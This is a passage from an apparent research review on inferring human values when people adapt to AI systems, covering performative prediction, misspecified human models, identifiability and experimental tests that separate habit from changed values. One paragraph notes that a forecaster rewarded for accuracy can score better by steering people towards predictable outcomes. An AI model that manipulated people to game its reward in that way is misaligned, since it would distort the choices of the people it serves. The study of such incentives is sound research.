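Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, answers Morgenstern more optimistically than Simon did. He proves that a learner can efficiently find predictions that match outcomes on average, both overall and within many groups of people, no matter how the predictions affect those outcomes. This holds if outcomes stay within a fixed range and the predictions don't change the information the learner starts from.

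The proof uses algorithms that stay accurate on average even if an opponent chooses each outcome to make them wrong, and people's responses can't be harder to handle than that. The resulting predictions are partly random, which helps when a small change in the prediction makes the response jump. In the example where the outcome is 1 for predictions below a half and 0 otherwise, no single prediction is right. But a learner that predicts 0.49 or 0.51 with equal probability is right on average, because its average prediction is a half and the outcome is 1 half the time.

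Perdomo also proves that such predictions can be useless. Suppose, as an extreme case, that people do exactly what a service predicts, watching a film half the time if it predicts 50 per cent and always if it predicts 100 per cent. Every prediction is then accurate on average. Predicting 50 per cent for everyone is stable, but it explains none of the variation in what people do and has the highest squared error of any prediction. Predicting 100 per cent has no error because it makes everyone watch the film, though neither result shows whether they enjoyed it.

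In medicine, an accurate prediction can do much more harm than an inaccurate one. Fybish and Susnjak describe models that estimate a patient's risk of dying. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because the predicted risk is high, the patient may die as a result, and the prediction will appear accurate. They contrast this with a model that predicts which patients will have to return to hospital. If staff give those patients extra care and they stay well, the prediction turns out to be wrong because staff used it to help them.

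A forecaster rewarded for accuracy may have a reason to influence people. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that an expert advising someone on a decision scores better by steering them towards the option whose results are easiest to predict. Having several experts compete, so that one can gain only at another's expense, removes this incentive.

All these theories are about what people do. In the video example, the viewer went from 10 minutes of cooking videos a day to 13.33. The distribution map would be the same whether they had come to love cooking or had just clicked on what was at the top of the page. Strategic classification does include what people want, but assumes it never changes. Björkegren and colleagues, for example, assumed that each person had a natural way of using the phone, which they estimated from weeks without rewards for changing it. If someone who had texted friends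 for money had come to enjoy it and carried on, the model would have treated the extra texts as gaming or random variation.

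## How far wrong do inferred values go when the human model is out of date?

The models in the previous section only had to predict what people do. A reward learner also uses its human model to infer what people want, so an error in the model can become an error in the inferred values. No human model is perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors in those values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that small model errors can cause very large errors in the inferred values, but that under certain conditions the resulting error is limited.

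In their set-up, one or more numbers, θ, describe what the person wants, such as how much reaching a goal is worth. The reward error is the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one. The model error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of each choice and the probability the model gives it. It is zero if the model is exactly right.

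### How can a tiny error reverse the answer?

Suppose a person can set a dial anywhere from 0 to 1. People with θ near 1 prefer high settings, and people with θ near 0 prefer low ones. The learner observes a single setting, exactly 1, and infers that θ is near 1. But people with θ near 0 also hugely overvalue settings extremely close to 1, and the learner's model leaves this out. The range is so narrow that they still almost never choose a setting in it, so the model predicts their behaviour almost perfectly. However, the observed setting was in that range, and a learner whose model included the overvaluation would have inferred that θ was near 0.

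The general proof works the same way for any dataset in which actions can vary continuously. It takes a true θ far from the inferred one and makes the observed actions, and those extremely close to them, more likely for people with that θ. Narrowing the affected ranges makes the model error arbitrarily small, while the reward error stays above half the largest possible value.

Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice. The quirk has to match the exact actions in the dataset, and someone who had it would rarely produce that dataset.

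### When is the damage limited?

The guarantee needs two conditions. The first is that a learner with the correct human model could work out the true θ from the data. The second is strong log-concavity. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least some amount, c. Roughly, once raising θ has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues require this of both the person's real policy and the learner's model. They then show that

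average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × model error

where the model error is an average over the situations the person actually meets.

The reasoning is easiest to see with plenty of data. The learner chooses the θ that makes its model fit best. No model can fit better than the true one, so the chosen θ can fit better than the true θ by at most the model error. Because the curve bends, the fit worsens by at least c/2 times the squared distance from the chosen θ. The squared distance between the chosen θ and the true θ is therefore at most 2/c times the model error.

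A limited error can still be serious. In the cup example, where the robot's arm led the learner to infer the wrong favourite, the model error is 0.46. If the true difference between the cups is between −1 and 1, c is about 0.2 for the Boltzmann model, which limits the squared error to about 4.7. The learner inferred −1 when the truth was +1, which reverses the person's preference but gives a squared error of 4, within the limit.

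The second condition can also fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues give the example of a person crossing a small grid whose best move is up when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object to measuring the error in an inferred reward function by its distance from the true one. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the same outcome are very close but rank it in opposite ways, whereas rewards of 1 and 100 are far apart but may rank everything the same. They instead compare reward functions by how they rank policies. By that measure, they find that the standard human models don't guarantee that a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward function. An arbitrarily small mistake about how much people discount the future, or about where their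 actions lead, can make the inferred reward function badly wrong. These are worst-case results, and a single pair of reward functions is enough to prove them. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might help, if we could be sure of not ruling out the true one.

They also report that a wrong value of β in the Boltzmann model does not change the inferred ranking. So if practice with a machine only made people more reliable at picking the best option, a learner with the old β would still infer the right order of preferences.

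### What happened in the experiments?

Hong and colleagues first simulated people crossing a grid to reach a goal. The grid contained lava to avoid and a less valuable stopping place on the way, and moves went astray 30 per cent of the time. Some of the simulated people underestimated that risk and others were short-sighted. The learner assumed neither bias and had to infer how much the goal was worth. The error in its inferred reward was small when the error in its human model was small, and grew less than proportionally as the model error increased.

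This is much better than the theory guarantees. For false beliefs about where moves lead, the paper's formula limits the model error to a multiple of the error in those beliefs, and that multiple is at least 75,000 with the grid experiment's settings.

The same pattern appeared in a game about landing a spacecraft, where the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad. In one version, the simulated pilots were only partly trained. Each pilot's skill stayed fixed, though, so this doesn't show what happens when people improve while the learner is collecting data.

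For the human test, ten people played a simplified version of the game. They tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate all ten and treated it as the true human policy. They then gave the learner a series of human models that mixed this policy with near-perfect play. The more of the human policy the mixture contained, the smaller the reward error.

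The result is encouraging, but the test was easy. The learner had to infer only one number, and each new model was a step straight towards the right answer. Engineers who revise a human model don't know the right answer, and may fix one error while adding another.

### Is the bias or the wrong model to blame?

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases such as optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. An observer tried to infer their rewards using either the right model of the bias or the Boltzmann model. In small, randomly generated problems, using the wrong model harmed the inference far more than the biases did. An observer that assumed Boltzmann behaviour could become confident in a false answer and so do worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guesses.

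In one example, a small reward is nearby and a larger one is further away. A person who looks no more than four steps ahead sees only the small one and goes to it. The Boltzmann observer assumes the person considered both, and infers that they value the small reward almost as much as the larger one.

If the observer has the right model of a person, the person's biases can even make their values easier to infer. A simulated driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars regardless of how much they cared about speed, so the observer learned almost nothing about their values. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared a lot about speed, and merged otherwise. This gave the observer about half of the information it needed to identify the driver's reward function.

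Observers that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than those that assumed Boltzmann behaviour. This suggests that a kitchen robot could benefit from even a rough allowance for the effort of reaching round its arm. However, all of these people were simulated, and each had only one bias.

### What if the person had different options?

A human model also includes assumptions about what the person could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye. They never noticed the cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

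The researchers simulated five kinds of mismatch between the options a person had and the options the robot assumed, with 24 cases of each. They measured the robot's loss as how much worse it did than a robot that knew the person's real options. The median loss was zero for every kind, so the wrong assumption often made no difference. But one kind had an average loss of 2.06 and a maximum of 24.7. The two kinds most similar to it had average losses of 0.23 and about zero.

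In the worst kind of mismatch, the person has some options that are missing from the robot's list, and the best option is on the list but not available to the person. The person's choice may then be the worst option on the list. In one case, a person wanted a short route with little lava but had only two bad routes to choose from, and took the slightly better one. It was longer and crossed more lava than anything else on the robot's list, so the robot inferred that the person liked lava and long routes.

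Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, which makes this worst kind of error less likely. That wouldn't help in the peanuts example, where the robot already assumed too many.

A new system can easily create the worst kind of mismatch. Suppose a video service moves a viewer's favourite series off the front page and puts unfamiliar ones in its place. The viewer has in effect lost the best option and gained others that the old human model doesn't include. If they pick one of the new series, the learner has a sign that its model is wrong, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should then fall back on some safe behaviour. But if they pick an old series they don't much like, the learner gets no such sign.

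### What kind of error does adaptation cause?

When people adapt to a machine, their behaviour usually changes across many situations and doesn't depend on which actions are in a dataset, unlike the behaviour of the people with the dial. Hong and colleagues' worst case is therefore a poor description of model drift, but adaptation causes other problems.

Many users adapt in the same direction, so the errors in estimates of their preferences don't cancel out. Suppose a learner estimates how much each of 1,000 people prefers one cup to another. If each estimate is wrong by about two units in a random direction, the average will typically be wrong by only about 0.06. If the robot's arm makes the same cup two units harder for everyone to reach, the average will be wrong by two units, and adding more people won't reduce the error.

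The model error also depends on what the machine does. Hong and colleagues' guarantee uses the model error measured on the person's current behaviour and situations, and a new machine changes both. In the cup example, the model error was zero until the robot arrived. An engineer who measures a small model error before deployment can't use it to bound the reward error afterwards.

Researchers have mostly studied simpler errors. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work that allowed for people's mistakes assumed their policy stayed the same over time.

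### Why can two good models disagree after deployment?

Lucas objected that an economic model's past accuracy is little evidence of what will happen under a new policy, and the same is true of human models. Suppose an online shop always lists a customer's usual brand first, and the customer buys it 73 per cent of the time. One model explains this by a preference for the brand, and another by a habit of taking whatever is first. Both fit the shop's records equally well, however many years the records cover. The shop then installs a recommender that puts a different brand first and the usual one second. The preference model still predicts that the customer will buy the usual brand 73 per cent of the time, while the habit model predicts 27 per cent if there are only two brands.

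The same can happen when actions start to have different consequences. Skalse and Abate describe a grid where the ground is either slippery or firm. On slippery ground, someone who tries to go right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. To use invented numbers, suppose one reward function gives 1 for any of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Trying to go right is worth 1 on average under both, so we can't tell from a person's behaviour on slippery ground which one they have. On firm ground, trying to go right always moves them straight right, which is worth 1 under the first and −1 under the second. A robot that steadied someone's movements could therefore reveal a difference in values that couldn't have been detected in earlier data.

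The usual remedy in economics is a structural model, which represents people's goals, beliefs and constraints separately. Modellers hope that a new policy will change only some of these, and that they can work out which. In the shop, a structural model would have one term for the brand and another for its place in the list. The modeller could not estimate the size of each term from the old records, because the brand and the place never varied separately.

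### Would a more accurate model of people help?

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, took the opposite approach. They built a model called Centaur by further training a language model, Llama 3.1, on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments where they compared the two. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to people's actual choices was about 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models.

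Centaur also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the experiments. In one test, people chose between three options, while the specialised model had been fitted to a similar task with two. Centaur gave the actual choice a probability of about 66 per cent, compared with about 38 per cent for the specialised model and 33 per cent for random guessing. A structural model that represents goals and beliefs separately can therefore still be wrong about how people use them.

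But predicting someone's next choice is easier than predicting how they will adapt. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur on a task with two options, one of which paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. After 50 rounds, the payout rates swapped without warning. People usually notice after several rounds and switch. A model that repeats the last choice can predict most rounds correctly, because people repeat themselves too, but when it plays by itself it will tend to stay with the option that now pays out less often.

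Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted choices in the task better than the original Llama, although these choices came from a simple simulated learner, not people. When Centaur played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. The original Llama adapted more realistically. In a card-sorting test where the rule changes without warning, a specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur, which had not been trained on that test.

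Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play another two-option task by itself, and found that it scored and explored much as people did. Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on the same task and found that, unlike people, it did not adjust its exploration to the number of choices left. Another study, reported in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, suggests that Centaur relied on memorised patterns.

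The difference between the two tests matters for anyone designing an adaptive system. Centaur predicts a person's next choice from a record of all their earlier ones, which already shows any adaptation that has begun. An engineer deciding whether to give a robot a new policy has no such record, because nobody has used the robot with that policy. The model has to generate the whole course of adaptation itself.

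### Is it better to refit the model or to improve its structure?

A flexible model can be refitted to new data after people adapt. Training Centaur took about five days on a single graphics processor, so computing power need not stop a company from refitting such a model often. But refitting can start only after people have changed, and it makes the predictions accurate again without explaining the change. In the shop, a refitted model would soon predict that the customer now buys a different brand, but it wouldn't show whether they had come to prefer it. Centaur predicts choices without inferring a reward function, so a reward learner would still need some account of how wants lead to choices.

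Learning that account from data is also difficult. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes an earlier attempt to learn people's biases and their rewards in separate steps that ran into significant practical problems.

Binz and colleagues' work suggests a way to combine the two approaches. They studied an experiment in which people chose between products using expert ratings. They used an AI model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a simple rule to explain the choices, then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. They used these to revise the rule, which then fitted the data as well as Centaur did and was still easy to understand. Engineers could use a flexible model in the same way to find what their structural model omits, such as the effort of reaching round a robot's arm.

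The revised rule had still been tested only on choices people had already made, so like any other model it could fail under new conditions. To find out whether a human model will still be accurate after the machine changes, engineers have to make the change for some people and see what they do. The shop, for example, could list the brands in random order for a few customers before it installs the recommender.

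## Can adapted behaviour be told apart from changed values?

The person in the kitchen took the left cup 73 per cent of the time before the robot arrived, but takes it only 27 per cent of the time with the robot's arm in the way. A reward learner has to infer whether they still prefer the left cup but find it awkward to reach, or now prefer the right one. This is a question of identification, which asks whether even unlimited data could single out one explanation.

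A person's behaviour depends on what they want, what they believe, how hard each action is for them and how they choose given all this. At least five explanations fit the kitchen record equally well. The table shows how often the person would take the left cup under each explanation.

| Explanation | Robot on | Robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Effort: prefers left by one unit, but reaching past the arm costs two | 27% | 73% |
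| Belief: prefers left by one, but expects an even chance that the arm will knock the cup over, which would cost four | 27% | 73% |
| Presence: prefers right by one when the robot hands it over, and left by one otherwise | 27% | 73% |
| Habit: prefers left by one, but a habit pulls them to the right with a strength of two | 27% | 27% at first |
| Changed values: now prefers right by one, and doesn't mind the arm | 27% | 27% |

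Observing more mornings with the robot on would not help distinguish the five explanations. Any given choice has the same probability under all five, so seeing it does not change the odds between them.

### Why not choose the simplest explanation?

When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this does not work for inferring values. They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of a person's skill, bias and carelessness. Any reward function can fit any behaviour when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces exactly what the person did.

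They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Three absurd explanations turn out to be among the shortest:

- The person wants nothing, and follows a fixed rule that produces these actions.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and always does what they most want.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do at each moment, and always does what they least want.

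Any explanation that fits the behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, so it can't be much shorter than a bare description of that behaviour. Each absurd explanation adds only a line or two to that description. A realistic one has to add much more, such as how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision. Armstrong and Mindermann present this last claim as a conjecture and support it with examples.

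Their other result is that reversing both the sign of the reward function and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged and makes the program hardly any longer. In the kitchen, the reversed person prefers the right cup by one unit, enjoys leaning round the arm by two, and tends to pick the worse option (β = −1 in the Boltzmann formula). They take the left cup 73 per cent of the time without the robot and 27 per cent with it, exactly like the person who prefers left and dislikes leaning. We couldn't tell the two apart by rearranging the kitchen, because their choices would match in every arrangement.

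A program's length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language that expresses the true explanation in a single character. The results therefore apply to languages that can express simple operations, such as reversing a sign, in a short program.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, compares values with physics. If two physical theories always make the same predictions, it doesn't matter in practice which one we use. The choice matters a great deal with values, because a robot that serves the reversed person will do the opposite of what the real person wants.

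Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observation alone can't give a learner the "normative assumptions" it needs about what people are likely to want and how rational they are. They point out that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share such assumptions. The modest assumption that people choose better options more often than worse ones excludes the reversed person, but it doesn't exclude any of the five people in the table, who all behave sensibly given what they want, believe and are used to.

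### Wants, beliefs and costs

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s as dynamic discrete choice, and computer scientists have studied it as inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function, beliefs about what each action will lead to, and a discount factor, which is how much a person values later rewards relative to immediate ones. Without further assumptions, nobody can infer a unique combination of the three from behaviour.

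Behaviour alone gives us too little information to work out the rewards and beliefs behind it. Suppose there are only two situations, with two possible actions in each. Behaviour gives us two numbers, the probability of the first action in each situation. To explain them we need four rewards, four beliefs about which situation comes next, and a discount factor, which makes nine unknowns.

Researchers usually reduce the number of unknowns by making assumptions, most commonly "rational expectations", the assumption that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The analyst can then measure those probabilities and treat the beliefs as known. This may be reasonable for commuters on a familiar road, but not for someone who has just met a robot. Suppose the robot never knocks anything over, but the person thinks it does so half the time. A learner that assumes rational expectations will treat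 the person as expecting no spills and infer that they prefer the right cup. Rawat and Rust warn that methods which learn directly from recorded behaviour, without modelling the environment, make this assumption implicitly.

Another approach is to fix the reward of one action in each situation. In the kitchen, we could assume that leaving without a drink is worth zero and measure both cups against it. If the robot makes the person more eager to leave, the inferred value of both cups will fall, even though the person likes them as much as before. The model would still fit the choices perfectly, so we couldn't detect the error by checking the fit.

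Researchers can sometimes fix the whole reward function. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that a server wants only to win the game. They could then use the direction of each serve to infer what players believed about their chances, and they concluded that distorted beliefs explained some poor choices. Conversely, if we knew what the person in the kitchen believed about the arm, we could infer more about what they want. For a product with millions of users, it is usually easier to find out what people believe than to know in advance what they value.

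These methods can work well when the assumptions are roughly right. Rawat and Rust cite field experiments in which a model fitted to the control group accurately predicted how the treated group would behave. They also say that researchers have done relatively little work on people who are not fully rational, and on whether such people choose poorly because they hold false beliefs or because they struggle to find the best option.

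### Switching the robot off

The obvious experiment in the kitchen is to switch the robot off, move its arm out of the way and see which cup the person takes. Suppose for now that effort and changed values are the only possible explanations, and that the learner gives them equal probability at the start. The person will now take the left cup with probability 0.73 if the cause was effort, but still with probability 0.27 if their values changed.

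Each left cup therefore multiplies the odds in favour of effort by 2.72, and each right cup divides them by 2.72. If effort is the true explanation, ten mornings will produce an average of 7.3 left cups and 2.7 right cups, or 4.6 more left cups than right. Since 2.72 to the power of 4.6 is about 100, ten mornings typically give odds of about 100 to 1 for the true explanation.

The odds vary from run to run. If the person takes the left cup six times out of ten, the odds are only about 7 to 1, while eight times out of ten gives about 400 to 1. About 7 per cent of the time the person will take each cup five times, leaving the odds even, and about 3 per cent of the time the result will favour the wrong explanation. Twenty mornings typically give odds of 10,000 to 1.

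A change in behaviour can come partly from effort and partly from changed values. If the person took each cup half the time with the robot off, we would infer that they no longer cared which cup they got and that the arm added one unit of effort. Half of the original change would then be due to effort and half to changed values.

### When does the test give the wrong answer?

The test assumes that switching off the robot removes its effects on the person as well as its effects on the kitchen. This is not a safe assumption, because some drivers kept taking long glances away from the road after their lane-keeping assistance was off. If the person has a strong habit of reaching to the right, they will keep doing so with the robot off. After ten mornings in which the habit did not fade, the test would typically give odds of 100 to 1 in favour of changed values, even though the person still preferred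 the left cup.

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 86 medical students practised diagnosing cases, some with advice from a simulated AI and some without. The AI was right about most cases but consistently wrong about one difficult kind. Later, without any advice, the students who had used the AI got 26 per cent of cases of that kind wrong, compared with 1 per cent for the others. On new, ambiguous cases, they chose the AI's mistaken answer 76 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the others.

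These students had picked up a bad rule for reaching a diagnosis. Nothing suggests that they cared less about getting it right, although a static learner would infer that they did.

Lost skill has a similar effect. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite observational evidence that doctors found fewer precancerous growths in unaided colonoscopies after working routinely with AI. The doctors presumably still wanted to find them. But a fall in performance when a tool is removed does not by itself show that a skill has declined, because anyone does worse without a useful tool. To show a decline, we need to know how the same people would have done unaided if they had never used the tool.

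The test can also go wrong in the other direction, when a preference depends on the machine being there. Someone may enjoy drinking from the right-hand cup because the robot hands it to them. When the robot is off, they go back to the left cup, and the learner concludes that they chose the right one only for convenience. If the robot then moves its arm and stops offering the right cup, it takes away something the person liked.

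A habit of reaching to one side is easier to detect if we also swap the cups. Suppose the person's old favourite is now on the right. If they still prefer it by one unit and the habit still pulls them to the right with a strength of two, they will take it 95 per cent of the time. If they have instead come to prefer the other cup, they will take their old favourite only 27 per cent of the time. A few mornings would be enough to tell. This works only if the habit is tied to the side and not to the cup.

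A test that never varies the choice in this way can be impossible to interpret. In another experiment that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed, one group of medical students received feedback on both their own answers and the AI's. Later, working without help, they got 56 per cent right on cases with a hidden sign of disease, compared with 48 and 46 per cent in two groups that had received the AI's advice without feedback. But the correct answer to all of those cases was "positive", so the students may have learned to spot the sign or just become more inclined to answer "positive". They did slightly worse than the other groups on the remaining cases, which fits the second explanation.

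### What can a recovery curve add?

If the robot stays off for several weeks, the learner can track how the person's choices change. The table shows how often the person would take the left cup under three of the explanations, assuming the habit loses half its strength each week.

| Weeks since switch-off | Effort | Fading habit | Changed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 27% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 27% |
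| 2 | 73% | 62% | 27% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 27% |

An immediate return to the old behaviour suggests effort, or a preference that depended on the robot's presence. A gradual return rules out a lasting change in values as the whole explanation, but it could mean that a habit faded, a skill came back or experience corrected a false belief. It could also mean that the person came to prefer the right cup and then changed back, in which case their values did change but the curve doesn't show it. If the old behaviour never returns, the person may have new values or a habit that doesn't fade.

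The circumstances of the recovery can narrow down the explanation. Suppose the person spends the first month in another house, without either cup. A skill that needs practice will not have improved by the time they get home, but a habit that fades with time will have weakened.

A recovery curve also needs a comparison with people who never had the machine, since they change too. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues show how much this can matter in a study of 375 people who held false beliefs about psychology. One group talked to an AI that tried to correct the belief, and another had a neutral conversation with an AI. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief was 36.6 points lower in the first group than in the second immediately afterwards, and 20.8 points lower two months later.

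The correction's apparent effect shrank by 15.8 points, but only 6.0 of those points came from belief rising in the corrected group. The other 9.8 came from belief falling in the neutral group, where nobody had tried to change it. Part of that fall may be a statistical effect, because the researchers had picked each person's strongest misconception, and extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the second time. A fifth of the neutral group had also dropped out, so the share of the decrease that came from this group is between 39 and 64 per cent, depending on what we assume about the missing people.

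### Varying what the machine does

Switching a machine off for weeks is expensive, and users may object. Researchers can instead vary its behaviour at random while it stays in use. For example, the robot could pick at random each morning which cup its arm will block.

If the person prefers the left cup by one unit and the arm adds two units of effort to reaching the cup it blocks, they will take the left cup 27 per cent of the time when the left cup is blocked and 95 per cent of the time when the right cup is blocked. The log odds of taking the left cup are −1 and 3. Their average, 1, is the preference, and half their difference, 2, is the effort. If the person has instead come to prefer the right cup by one unit and doesn't mind the arm, they will take the left cup 27 per cent of the time in both cases.

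Because the coin decides, the result can't be due to a chipped cup or to the person giving up coffee. The method assumes that the arm is equally awkward on either side, and that one morning's obstruction doesn't affect the next morning's choice. Random variation is a good way to measure effort, but it can't separate a preference from a long-standing habit. A habit of reaching to the right would be present whichever cup the arm blocked, so it would look like a preference for the right cup.

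Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a general result about evidence from more than one environment. They assume that people make a sequence of choices and follow a version of the Boltzmann model that takes later rewards into account. An observer who sees these people in only one environment can't tell what they enjoy now from what they expect to enjoy later. Someone who walks to a distant shop may like the walk or may like what the shop sells. They prove that for any guess about how good each situation is for the person in the long run, some reward function makes the guess true and fits the behaviour exactly.

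Observing behaviour in two environments is usually enough to solve this problem. If the same actions lead to sufficiently different results in each, at most one reward function fits the behaviour in both, apart from a constant added to every reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two environments are not enough if we can adjust the rewards in each, without changing behaviour there, so that the adjusted rewards match.

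The theorem requires the analyst to know how each environment works and how reliably people choose. It also requires the person to have the same reward function in both environments, which is what we want to find out when their values may have changed. The theorem can still be useful because if no single reward function fits the person's behaviour in both environments, at least one of the assumptions must be false. But the mismatch doesn't show whether the person's values changed or they misunderstood one of the environments.

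The environments also have to differ enough, because when they are too similar, Cao and colleagues note, small errors in measuring behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred rewards. Suppose that instead of switching the robot off, we moved its arm slightly, so that reaching past it took 1.9 units of effort instead of 2. The person would then choose the left cup 28.9 per cent of the time if the effort explanation were right, and still 26.9 per cent if their values had changed. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 would take about 4,500 mornings, compared with ten when the robot is switched off.

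A learner needs fewer environments if it can choose them. According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the number of environments needed grows with the logarithm of the number of situations, so each tenfold increase in situations adds the same number of environments. This assumes the learner can place the person in any environment. Armstrong and Mindermann add that more environments may not help if we don't know how rational the person is, as the example of the reversed person shows.

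### Comparing people, and asking them

Comparing users with similar people who never had the machine shows how much of a change the machine caused, but not whether it changed users' values or only their habits. If listeners with a music service come to play more jazz than listeners without one, the service is responsible, but they may have learned to love jazz or may just be leaving the playlist on. The comparison is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is most plausible if people were randomly assigned to get the machine or not.

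Replaying old prompts on a new chatbot separates changes in the machine from changes in what people write, but it doesn't show why people write differently. We can run a similar test on people by showing them a set of options they chose from a year ago, laid out exactly as before. Since the options are the same, a different choice would show that something in the person had changed. The test fails if people remember their earlier answer and try to match it.

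None of these methods involves asking the person, which is the simplest source of evidence. The learner could ask whether they expect the arm to knock the cup over, and separately which cup they would want if both were within easy reach. The first question is particularly useful because it separates effort from belief, which the switch-off test can't do. If the person is worried about spills, the robot's owner can also show them that the arm stops in time and see whether they go back to the left cup.

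People's answers about what they want are harder to check. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values can depend on the order of the questions. They also describe an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. People who know that a system is learning from their answers may also choose their answers to influence it. So a stated want is also behaviour that needs a human model to interpret it. Its errors are at least different from those of cup choices, since an arm in the way doesn't make it harder to say "left".

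Asking people whether they are glad of a change doesn't separate changed values from changed habits. The jazz lover is probably glad, and the driver who no longer looks over their shoulder might not be once someone points it out. But people can also be glad of a habit, such as keeping a longer gap to the car in front, and can regret a real taste, such as a new love of gambling. Someone whose values have changed will also tend to judge the change by their new values. And the answers may not be stable. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, some people changed their minds about which of two choices was rational after hearing an argument for the other one.

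### Is there a sharp line to find?

One objection to separating adapted behaviour from changed values is that a learned taste and an adapted habit are not really different. Someone who listens to jazz every day for a year gets better at following it, comes to expect pleasure from it and starts to put it on without thinking. These are changes in skill, belief and habit, and it is hard to say what further change would count as a change in values.

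The answer partly depends on how we describe the outcomes. If the reward function ranks kinds of music, the listener's values have changed, because jazz has moved above pop. If it ranks amounts of musical pleasure, their values haven't changed, and they have found a new way to get that pleasure. We could redescribe almost any change of taste like this, by describing what the person wants in more general terms. We can't tell from behaviour which description to use, so the objection is right that the line between adapted behaviour and changed values depends partly on a choice by whoever builds the model.

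Changes in behaviour respond differently to things a designer can do, whatever we call them. A change made to save effort disappears when the robot's arm moves out of the way. Good evidence corrects a false belief, and practice restores a lost skill. A habit of reaching to the right is limited to the kitchen, whereas someone who has come to prefer a certain kind of cup will also choose it in a friend's house or a shop, and might pay more for it. A learner can test each of these predictions without first deciding what counts as a value. Some cases will be unclear, such as someone who keeps choosing the cup on the right for months and says, when asked, that they suppose they like it now. The learner can then at least report which of these changes it has tested for and which it has not.

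A robot may still have to act before it can tell whether a person has adapted to it or changed their values. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most current methods pick one of the reward functions that fit the observed behaviour, more or less arbitrarily, and treat it as true. They propose keeping all of them and choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. They also calculate how bad that result could be, to show whether the learner knows enough to act. Suppose that offering the wrong cup gives the person a loss of 1, while leaving both within reach gives a loss of 0.2 because they have to fetch their own. A robot that can't tell which cup they prefer should then leave both within reach. That also moves its arm out of the way, so the person's next few choices will be better evidence of what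 they want.

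## How can values be learned from a person who is still learning?

Someone who joins a film service may watch some comedies before discovering that they enjoy thrillers most. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people already choose nearly as well as they can, so it treats the early comedies as a sign that the viewer likes comedies. Similarly, if someone steering a robot arm for the first time keeps overshooting a cup, the method may wrongly infer that they want the arm to stop behind the cup.

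The Boltzmann choice model treats errors as random slips that are as likely on the hundredth day as on the first. Beginners' errors, however, tend to go in the same direction, depend on what the person has tried so far, and become rarer with practice.

### What can an observer work out?

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, by Karim Abdel Sadek, Mark Bedaywi, Rhys Gould and Stuart Russell, studies this problem mathematically. A "learner", here the viewer, repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward for it. A "predictor" sees the actions but not the rewards, and has to estimate the fixed reward function. The predictor cannot do this without some assumption about how the viewer learns, and the paper examines two.

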